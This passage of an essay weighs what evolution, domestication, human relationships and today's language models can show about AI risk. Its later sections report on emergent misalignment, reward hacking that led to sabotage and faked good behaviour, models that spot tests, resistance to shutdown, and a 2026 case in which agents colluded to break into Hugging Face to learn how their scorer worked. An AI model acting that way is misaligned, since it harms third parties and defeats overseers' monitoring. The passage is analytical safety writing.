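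Some defenders of the analogy use it only as a source of hypotheses. They say it draws attention to features of AI training that might cause trouble, and that once someone has noticed those features, they can forget evolution and think about AI directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that even this use gives newcomers a false sense of understanding how AI works. It compares the analogy to estimating a war's casualties from the average of past wars. That average may be a reasonable guide before the war starts, but even poor reports from the front are more useful once they arrive.

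### One lifetime as the unit

Pope also objects to the argument from goals on the grounds that nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment. The argument's supporters treat that environment as training and the modern world as the setting where the trained system is used. But each person starts life with a fresh brain and learns from rewards and surprises in the world they are born into. A hunter-gatherer and an accountant are the results of separate training runs, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

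If we compare training with a lifetime, the genome's role is to specify how the brain grows and what it finds rewarding, and experience shapes the rest. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* likens evolution to a developer who tries to set an AI system's goals by choosing only the network's layout and the training algorithm's settings, which nobody attempts. A genome may be unable to make every adult, whatever their upbringing, care about something as abstract as fitness. If so, evolution's failure to do it is very weak evidence about developers, who directly shape the equivalent of the finished brain.

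The human case looks more reassuring if we instead compare the brain's reward system with the values a person ends up with. People born blind miss many visual rewards, yet they don't seem to care less about others. Neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly, but they don't do it to themselves. They have learned to care about their families and their work, and they would rather keep caring about them than maximise the reward signal that shaped those values.

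These examples count against the fear that a trained system will want only its own reward. They give less reason to think that a developer can choose what it wants instead. People who love their children learned to do so through an inherited reward system that nobody designed and nobody can yet describe in full. That system also doesn't produce the same result in everyone, since a minority of people feel little reluctance to kill.

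Billions of people have lived in very different surroundings, and their lives provide a large sample of how human brains turn experience into values. But human brains are only one kind of learning system, so these lives count as only one case of how learning systems in general form values.

A brain is at least a closer analogy to a neural network than evolution is, because brains and networks both learn through many small adjustments within one individual. Pope doesn't claim much more than that, and says in a footnote that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

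### Breeding instead of evolving

Boudry and Friederich also compare AI development to selection, but they disagree with Dan Hendrycks about what does the selecting. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies will act on AI systems as natural selection acts on animals, and will make the systems selfish. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit it. Market competition between AI systems arguably meets all three.

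As Boudry and Friederich point out, dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet most breeds are friendly and obedient because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Blind selection tends to favour animals that look after themselves, but breeders can select for any traits they like. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, a test that house cats barely meet because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by that test, since people decide which models to build, copy and withdraw.

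Domestication gives Boudry and Friederich comparison cases, which the argument from human evolution lacks. People have domesticated dogs, cattle, sheep, pigs and many crops, and these often have living wild relatives. Dogs and wolves share a recent ancestor but treat people very differently, and the most obvious difference in their histories is that people chose which dogs bred. This is decent evidence that it matters who or what does the selecting.

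Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could train AI to do the same. Breeders who didn't understand heredity sometimes got results they hadn't wanted, such as poisonous potatoes. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular essay with the same title, Boudry (2025) notes that cattle and pigs still struggle when being slaughtered, despite thousands of years of selection for docility. They inherited that instinct from wild ancestors, and AI systems don't have any.

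No domesticated animal is more intelligent than its breeder. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what its developers are selecting for and fake it. They reply that a system which hides selfish aims must already have them, so selection for hiding can't explain where they came from. For the explanation to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of systems without the developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address the argument of Hubinger and Soares, in which a single training run can produce the unwanted goal. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does.

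Domestication ends when the animals escape and breed by themselves. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In ecosystem scenarios, the systems best at avoiding deletion leave the most copies. In another article, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that people have fought pests and germs for centuries and have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. AI systems could also evolve faster than germs, because they could pass on acquired improvements instead of relying on lucky mutations. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues call for "absolute and complete" human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry agrees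 about the danger but thinks it is further off than they suggest.

Boudry and Friederich think that an AI system that escaped human control might, instead of coming under blind selection, plan its own successors and choose their traits as deliberately as a breeder does. No animal has ever done that, so we can't learn from wolves or dogs what it would choose.

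## Do human relationships show whether it is safe to let a more intelligent system decide?

A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and a mother decides nearly everything for her baby. If such relationships usually go well for the one who knows less, perhaps people could also let a far more intelligent AI system decide things for them. Pessimists say that a baby's power over its mother is the only known example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Optimists say that people have become more moral as they have learned more, so a wiser system should decide better than people do.

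### Hinton's only example

When news broke in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google, he asked a journalist to name a less intelligent thing that controls a more intelligent one. The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) reports that he suggested Covid, then rejected it because the virus makes no decisions and is "not in charge". He took little comfort from the remaining example, a baby and its mother, because a mother can't stand her baby's crying and he expects AI to be much further ahead of people than a mother is of her baby.

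He repeated the point in December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. "The only good example I know of is a baby controlling a mother," he said, adding that evolution had to put a lot of work into it.

By August 2025 he had turned the example into a proposal. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes him calling it "the only model we have" and arguing that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI systems, so that the systems still care about people once they are smarter than people. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He didn't know how to do this technically. At a later talk in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he described the idea as "the best I can do here, so far". (He has also called for a ban on developing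 superintelligence.)

### How many examples are there?

The answer depends on what "control" and "more intelligent" mean. In a weak sense, a baby controls its mother if it changes what she does to its own benefit. In a stronger sense, it must also be able to correct, stop or overrule her, which is the power people would lose if they lost control of a more intelligent system. "More intelligent" can mean better at thinking in general or just better informed about the task at hand.

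| Less and more intelligent side | Changes what the other does | Can overrule the other | Gap is in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby and mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Employer and expert | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elected minister and civil servants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person with severe dementia and guardian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parasite and host | Yes | No | Yes |

The owner of an airline may be unable to fly a plane but can dismiss the pilots. A minister can reject a tax law drafted by officials who understand tax far better, although the officials can delay the work. A person with severe dementia affects what their guardian does, but only a court can remove the guardian. A parasitic fungus can make an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws on a leaf before dying, which helps the fungus spread.

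All five pairs are examples if we use the weak sense of control and accept a gap in either sense of intelligence. Three are still examples if the gap has to be in general ability, and two are if the less intelligent side has to be able to overrule the other. None of the five, including the mother and baby, meets both requirements.

Hinton would presumably exclude the fungus for the same reason as Covid. But a newborn doesn't decide anything when it cries, so requiring a controller to make decisions would exclude the newborn too. Without that requirement, the virus would count as a controller. A better example for Hinton is an older baby who drops a spoon from a highchair, watches its mother pick it up, and drops it again. That baby does seem to be making decisions, but its mother can end the game by putting the spoon away.

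Even if there were only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, that would be weaker evidence of danger than it seems. In most pairs of species, such as chimpanzees and mice, neither controls the other, so we should expect to find few pairs in which the less intelligent one is in control.

Hinton worries about a combination that no pair in the table has, a large gap in general ability with the weaker side formally in charge. FOX 29's *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes him asking people to imagine working for a playground of three-year-olds, who would be easy to get around. A real example is Henry VI, who became king of England before he was a year old. A council governed for him until he was about sixteen. The council did eventually give him the power, but its members were nobles who could check one another, and everyone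 expected the king to grow up.

### Control or care?

When a baby cries during a vaccination, its mother holds it still so the doctor can continue, because she is acting on what she thinks the baby needs rather than on what it demands. The example therefore shows that the mother cares for the baby, but that the baby has very little control over her. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as saying that "you can't fire your mother", whereas you can fire an assistant. He is in effect proposing that people give up the power to overrule AI systems and rely on the systems' goodwill.

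The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Hinton's longtime friend, objects to this. She told Egan that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency. Hinton could answer that people will lose control anyway, so the choice is between a system that cares about them and one that doesn't. They therefore disagree partly about whether people can keep control, and partly about how much keeping it matters if a system that cares about them takes over.

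As an existence proof of care, the example succeeds. A very capable being can look after a much less capable one for years, at great cost to itself. It matters a good deal, though, how this came about. Zhao (2025) reports Hinton's own account, in which a mother can't bear the sound of crying, hormones reward her for nurturing, and she genuinely cares. Natural selection built all this because babies carry their mothers' genes. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when

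$$rb > c$$

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely they are related. For a mother and her baby, *r* is one half, so selection favours care that gains the baby more than twice what it costs her.

Parental care evolved separately in birds, mammals, and various fish, frogs and insects, so it isn't a sample of one. In all these groups, care generally helped the carers' own genes survive. An AI system shares no genes with people, so it lacks the best-understood reason for such care. However, people adopt unrelated children and care for cats, which shows that an instinct to care can extend well beyond the relatives it evolved for. Developers might be able to produce such an instinct in an AI system by other means.

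Anyone who built a caring instinct into an AI system would have to be careful about what triggers it. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick gives the signals that prompt the warbler to feed its own young. An AI system that learned to respond to signs of human happiness might similarly produce those signs while neglecting the people. Even real mothers and babies have conflicting interests. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a baby benefits from more milk than it is in its mother's interest to give, since she may have other children to raise.

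Hinton argues that the maternal instinct would last. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports Hinton's point that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. A system that could rewrite its own code might keep its concern for people for the same reason. But almost any goal gives a system this reason to protect it, so if developers got the instinct slightly wrong, the system would also have a reason to keep the mistake.

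So developers would have to get it right early. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) quotes Hinton as saying they may manage it "because we're still in control". Work on a method has barely begun. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) starts from the idea that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, since people learn to care from many sources, not only their mothers.

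### Do people become more moral as they learn more?

The optimistic argument starts from history. People were once free to keep slaves and send children to work in factories, but most societies now forbid both. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* counts the loss of these freedoms as progress, and suggests that machines better than us at acting morally might take away others, such as the freedom to favour our own tribe.

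A trend in one species' history is poor evidence about machines unless something explains it. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer an explanation in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They accept that evolution produced many of our moral feelings, such as the feeling that we should put our own children first. We would probably have those feelings whether or not they were correct, so having them is weak evidence that they're correct.

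But some people believe that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. Evolution is unlikely to have produced this belief directly, because people who acted on it would have given strangers resources that could have gone to their relatives. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it came from reason. The ability to reason evolved because it helped people survive, but it also lets them discover things that were no use to their ancestors, such as advanced mathematics. They add that careful thinkers in different traditions have reached similar principles independently.

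If they are right, a much better reasoner than us should see the principle at least as clearly. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, AI systems have a decent chance of finding them and acting on them, whether or not their designers want this.

This is a much better argument than the historical trend alone, because it gives a mechanism that could also apply to machines. But the evidence that the mechanism works comes from one species. The thinkers in those different traditions were all social primates who cared about somebody before they began to reason about ethics. Reasoning may have widened a concern they already had, and we have no example of it creating concern in a being that started with none.

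The history also has other explanations. As people learned more, they also got richer, and the victims of injustice gained power. Enslaved people rebelled, and workers formed unions and won the vote, but chickens can't rebel or organize. According to Magdaleno, Hinton says we don't consider chickens worthy of rights because we think we are more intelligent than they are. Scientists know far more about animals' minds than they did a century ago, but people now kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. Concern for animals has grown as well, and some countries have banned battery cages. Still, progress has been slowest where the weaker side can't fight back, and people would be in that position if they handed power to a far more intelligent system.

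An impartial system might not favour people. Singer (2015) argues in *The logic of effective altruism* that AI should be judged by whether it promotes wellbeing for all sentient beings, not by whether it is friendly to us. He says that, considered impartially, the replacement of our species by another form of conscious intelligent life would not in itself be a catastrophe. He notes that human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans, and that its overall benefit is debatable. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us around in our present form. Someone who trusts a wiser system because it would be impartial has to accept that it might decide against them.

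### The orthogonality thesis

The main rival to the optimistic view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines it as the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A superintelligent system could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

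Bostrom warns against using human minds to judge what other minds could be like. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with all the minds that could exist. Even if learning made all humans kinder, we would know its effect on only a small group of similar minds.

The thesis can be true even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully understands them has to act on them. A system could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever ability that understanding requires.

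Leonard Dung adds in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A system might write the best ethics papers and still have only one goal, making paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have little reason to change it, since doing so would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

He also considers an argument from Olle Häggström that would rule such a system out. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If so, a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% favoured the claim that there are objective moral truths, and 41% favoured the claim about motivation. If these opinions were independent, about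 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to accept the claim about motivation.

The argument also offers less protection than it appears to. As Dung explains, the third claim concerns what counts as a *sincere* moral judgement. If a system says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, philosophers who accept the claim will conclude that its judgement wasn't sincere, but the claim doesn't rule out such a system.

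A better objection to Bostrom is that moral and general learning may depend on each other. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that it might be hard to build a highly intelligent system that has no sensitivity to moral considerations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. But the evidence about psychopaths only shows how these abilities fit together in human brains.

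The limited evidence from machines points the other way. Developers can train a program to maximise almost any score, and some game-playing programs have become very good at moving in circles to collect points instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks by having it maximise an arbitrary score. If they couldn't, a system able to handle those tasks could not have just any goal.

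Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so it counts against the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral but doesn't show how probable bad goals are. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three ways that intelligence might lead to good behaviour. A system might find that treating people well benefits it, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it.

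### Why people trust experts

People let surgeons operate on them without understanding surgery. This is usually sensible, but the surgeon's intelligence is only part of the reason.

Patients can trust surgeons partly because surgeons are human. They know what pain is and would not want to lose a leg, so a patient can leave a great deal unsaid. A far more intelligent AI system might not be like us in this way. Hinton told the Nobel Prize interviewer that such systems will "be like us" because they learn from examples of human behaviour, much as children do. That may make them easier to understand, but a system could learn to imitate people and still have different goals.

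Track records are more promising, since a system can make thousands of decisions while people check the results. The frequentist bound that was 0.05 after one success in one trial rises to about 0.997 after a thousand successes in a thousand trials, so we could be fairly confident of a failure rate below 0.3%. But this assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations that matter. Hinton, according to Magdaleno, worries about a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. If a system can recognise when people are testing it, good results may show only how it behaves in tests. A record in diagnosing illness is also little evidence of how the system would govern a country.

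A patient can also get a second opinion. If two doctors each make the wrong diagnosis 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the second opinion is worthless. Two copies of an AI system would nearly always make the same errors. Systems from rival companies would be more independent, but people would need a way to judge between them when they disagreed, and the systems might have reason to cooperate with each other.

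Penalties help keep experts honest. A surgeon who harms patients can lose money, a career or even their liberty. It is hard to find an equivalent for AI. Hinton pointed out to The Spectator that when a computer running an AI system fails, a stored copy can run on another one. People could threaten to delete every copy, but the threat would deter the system only if it minded being deleted and people were still able to delete it.

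Finally, people can usually take back the power to decide. Patients can refuse further treatment, companies can dismiss their advisers, and voters can remove a government. This makes the other safeguards much more useful, since knowing about a bad track record or getting a second opinion does little good if nobody can act on it. A far more intelligent system might well be able to stop people from taking that power back, and it would have a reason to, since power is useful for almost any goal.

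A far more intelligent system might have an excellent track record and some rivals, but we couldn't rely on either as we do with surgeons. It would probably lack a human nature, and nobody could count on being able to punish or dismiss it. People's trust in experts much cleverer than they are depends on conditions that could disappear as the gap in intelligence grows.

### Who has to prove what?

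In 2023 Hinton told The Spectator that with two alternatives and very little understanding of them, "you should say 50 per cent". Such a figure depends on how many alternatives someone lists, as the calculations with Laplace's rule showed. Hinton's view is easier to defend as he put it to the Nobel Prize interviewer, when he said that it is crazy to be sure either that everything will be fine or that AI will take over.

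The example of the mother and baby is only weak evidence that a handover would be dangerous, but that doesn't show that a handover would be safe. If an engineer gives a bad argument that a bridge will collapse, we know no more about whether the bridge is safe than we did before, and nobody has tested it. Evidence of safety has to be something we would be much less likely to see if the system were dangerous.

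How much of it we should demand depends on what is at stake. Suppose that handing over a decision brings a gain *B* if the system is safe and a loss *L* if it is dangerous, and let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. The expected gain is positive only if

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If people can take the decision back quickly, the loss may be no larger than the gain, in which case any *p* below 50% is low enough. If they can't, and the loss would be a thousand times the gain, *p* has to be below about 0.1%. To get there, someone who starts at even odds would need evidence that favours safety by about 1,000 to 1.

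Ordinary testing may not provide that. If a dangerous system has a 50% chance of recognising the tests and passing them, a safe system is at most twice as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Further tests add little evidence, because a system that recognised the first ones will probably recognise the rest.

An irreversible decision also gives people a reason to wait, even when handing over now has a positive expected value. Suppose *p*, the chance that the system is unsafe, is 10%, the gain if it is safe is 1, and the loss if it is unsafe is 5. Handing over now is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4. Suppose also that waiting would reduce the gain by a tenth but reveal whether the system is safe. People would then hand over only if it was, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the decision were reversible, they could learn the same thing by trying the system.

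Waiting also causes harm that people can't reverse. If a system could cure a disease, some patients would die during the delay. A less careful rival might also hand over power first. These harms can justify accepting a higher risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is low.

Handing over power gradually is one way to get some of the benefits sooner. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses Hinton's picture by making humans the parents, who give AI systems more influence as those systems show they are developing cooperatively. As long as people can reverse each step, they can learn from it with limited harm. They would need a different kind of evidence before taking a step they can't reverse, because a system that planned to stop cooperating after that step would have cooperated until then.

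## Do today's AI systems count as a second case?

People have also used the human case to predict what machines will never do. The language models behind today's chatbots can hold a conversation and write an essay, which only humans could do until a few years ago and which therefore seemed to require something only humans have. These models might give us a second case to compare with humans.

### The machines people had seen

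In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing listed things people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, use words properly, learn from experience, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do anything really new. People rarely gave reasons for these claims, and Turing thought most of them came from induction. A man sees thousands of machines in his life. They are ugly, each does one narrow job, and none varies its behaviour much, so he concludes that all machines must be like this.

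Turing replied that many of these limitations had to do with how little the machines could store. Until shortly before he wrote, very few machines could store even a thousand digits. The man therefore had a large sample of machines with tiny memories, which gave him hardly any evidence about machines with big ones. Turing compared this mistake to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

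The inference from humans goes wrong in a similar way. Everyone who could hold a conversation had a body, a childhood and a brain made of living cells. These always came together, so nobody could tell which of them, if any, conversation depended on.

### Does language require a body?

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that language requires a body. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, with a small adjustment to its parameters each time. It has no body, and no parent talked to it while it learned. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, judge that most chatbots are about as competent with language as people are, but say it is unclear how much chatbots understand. So a system can produce fluent text without a body or a childhood of its own.

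Someone who thinks that nobody can understand the word "hot" without having touched something hot can accept all of this. The dispute is then about understanding rather than fluency, and understanding is much harder to test. Pothos and Widdows think that humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, required invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness as well as language. Of these, they find that chatbots lack only a body and, apparently, self-awareness. But here too, the human record alone can't show whether a body was necessary.

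Bodies and childhoods may also have been necessary at an earlier stage, since the people who wrote the text that language models learn from had both. A teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while even a modest language model may train on hundreds of billions. This leaves open whether a system without a child's advantages could learn to speak from as little language as a child hears.

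Researchers can test some of these supposed requirements directly. Linguists have long argued about whether children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, since they master constructions they rarely hear. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes a method in which researchers delete a construction from the training text and see whether a model learns it anyway. Models have done so with several constructions, including odd phrases like "a beautiful five days". This shows that a learner can work out such a construction from indirect evidence, but not that children do it the same way.

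### How independent is the new case?

Language models got their language from humans, so they are not an independent origin of it in the biologist's sense, just as a girl who learns French from her parents hasn't invented French a second time.

Models may resemble people in more than vocabulary. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small models trained on simple stories with others trained on computer code, and concludes that the resemblance between a model's internal patterns and those in human brains comes from training on natural language. If so, some of the similarity between models and people is copied from human language, and we can't count it as evidence that every intelligent system would turn out this way.

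How much a model's training on human writing matters depends on the question. It hardly matters for testing the claim that fluent text requires a body, but it matters more when we try to explain why a model resists being switched off. One explanation is that almost any capable system with a goal has a reason to keep running. Another is that the model was trained on thousands of stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off. Both explanations predict the resistance about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

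The models are not independent of each other either. Companies train them on much the same text by much the same methods. The formula for effective sample size shows what this does to a large number of cases. If any two of fifty models have a correlation of 0.9 in some trait, together they count as

$$\frac{50}{1+49\times 0.9}\approx 1.1$$

independent cases. More models won't help, because with a correlation of 0.9 even a million of them count as 1.1. At a correlation of 0.5, the fifty models count as about two, and at 0.1 as about eight and a half. These correlations are only illustrations, and the true figure will differ from trait to trait. All the models may share a habit that comes from their common text and still differ in one that comes from a company's own training.

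The same thing happens within a single test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured one tendency with 30 questions, each asked in six wordings. Because a model's answers to different wordings of a question are correlated, Kaplan treated the sample size as 30 rather than 180.

### Strange abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an hour-long IQ test can tell us something about a stranger. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that this correlation is at best a fact about one species. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but we can't infer from this that they match people at everything else.

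Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An AI system may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, sometimes within the same field. An image classifier can correctly label a wide range of photographs but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. We would be alarmed if a person did that. But people also fall for optical illusions, and we don't take this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

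So sceptics can't judge a system's general ability from one ridiculous mistake, nor can enthusiasts judge it from one brilliant result, because both inferences rely on how abilities go together in humans. This argument has limits, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. That gives us some reason to generalise from one test to similar ones, but much less reason to generalise to kinds of task that nobody has tested.

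Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever outperform people at practically everything, at least while it works so differently from a brain. Even if they are right, a system that was very bad at folding laundry could still take control if it was much better than people at the particular skills that bring power. Passing every university exam wouldn't show that a system had those skills.

### Running the training again

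AI has one important advantage over human evolution as a source of evidence, because researchers can retrain a system with one thing changed. They can do this in an afternoon if the system is small.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) had two identical copies of a small language model play a game. The first copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the second received the same rewards at the same times regardless of what it answered. (Psychologists used this design to study learned helplessness in animals.) Schulz then trained both copies on a new task, and the copy whose answers had mattered learned it faster. Since the copies started out identical and received the same rewards, the difference must come from whether a copy's answers controlled its rewards. Thinking about human history could not have isolated a cause like this.

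For the dispute about unintended goals, the most useful experiments are those in which researchers trained a model on one thing and got another.

Jan Betley and colleagues took finished models and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further on a narrow set of examples, in this case computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the models behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The educational code had the same flaws, so the flaws alone can't have caused the effect. Perhaps the models learned what sort of assistant would hand over insecure code without a good reason.

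*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. If so, the model had the bad behaviour all along, presumably learned from human writing.

The effect is real but can be small. Kaplan reports a later study in which Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. Their rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format.

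A low rate may also be misleading. In his own experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of the models normally reasons step by step before it answers. Even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, and they changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Testing the model only in its normal setting would have missed this effect at harmful shares of up to three quarters.

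Fine-tuning a model on bad examples is a rather artificial way to produce bad behaviour, since developers don't usually do it on purpose. A team at the AI company Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, studied reward hacking, which happens in ordinary training when a model learns to collect its reward by cheating, for example by fooling the program that checks its code. Kaplan reports that the model in this study learned to cheat on real coding tasks and then showed misalignment on six evaluations, including sabotage and faking good behaviour. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chats, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks by itself.

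This is much closer to the outcome the argument from human evolution was meant to support, and it comes from a process developers actually use.

### Good behaviour can spread too

If bad examples in one area make a model worse in others, good examples might make it better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of the same model from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. The first version got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most of the text about AI. For the third and fourth, they added millions of invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved badly in the third version and well in the fourth.

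They then put each model in situations where it had to choose between two actions. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, other situations |
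|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. It's hard to conclude from these rates that the bad examples did much harm, especially as those examples made no difference in the other situations. But 9% and 6% are far below what guessing would produce. The good examples had a large effect, and it carried over to situations that the added documents had not covered.

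The second row of the table bears on independence. Removing what people had written about AI made the models choose the bad action less often. Some of their apparent desire for power and self-preservation therefore came from that writing rather than from intelligence or training alone.

The benefit lasted through the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When Tice and colleagues also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, after this training the model with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model's earlier training data contains many examples of it.

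Choosing between two written options is different from acting, and these models are far smaller than the leading ones. The method is also imperfect. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding relevant documents to the training text usually helped a model learn a fact but did not guarantee it, and that removing them did not always prevent the model from learning it. Each of Tice and colleagues' four models took about 20,000 hours of work by a high-end AI chip. The largest models take vastly more, so researchers can't simply retrain them to see what changes.

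The experiments show that training can give a model tendencies its developers never asked for, and that the examples it learns from can strengthen or weaken these tendencies. We could not have learned the second point from human evolution. But all the models were trained on human writing by similar methods, so we should be cautious about extending the results to other kinds of AI systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

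The experiments deal mostly with the text that models produce. In July 2026, many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) did something nobody had asked for.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. To see what they were capable of, it gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

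Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to fake the answers but believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took no part.

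This shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale to do serious, unauthorised things that no human directed. Before July, someone could reasonably have called that speculation.

It is much harder to say how likely such behaviour is. Of the 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 (58%) joined the attack. But METR says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and 700 is at most a few per cent of those. The rate depends on which agents are counted, which is the same reference class problem that arose for John Smith. The 700 were also not independent, since most were copies of a single model and they read one another's messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model.

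The behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This figure comes from the company's own tests, and the outside investigators did not examine how well the safeguards worked. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI systems to read most of the material.

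People lost control of these agents for a while, partly because nobody was watching closely enough. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs but not in these tests. By late August it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring, and it says the newer system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. After a security alert went off on 19 July, people traced the activity, began stopping the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that model was a research prototype the company had never meant to release.

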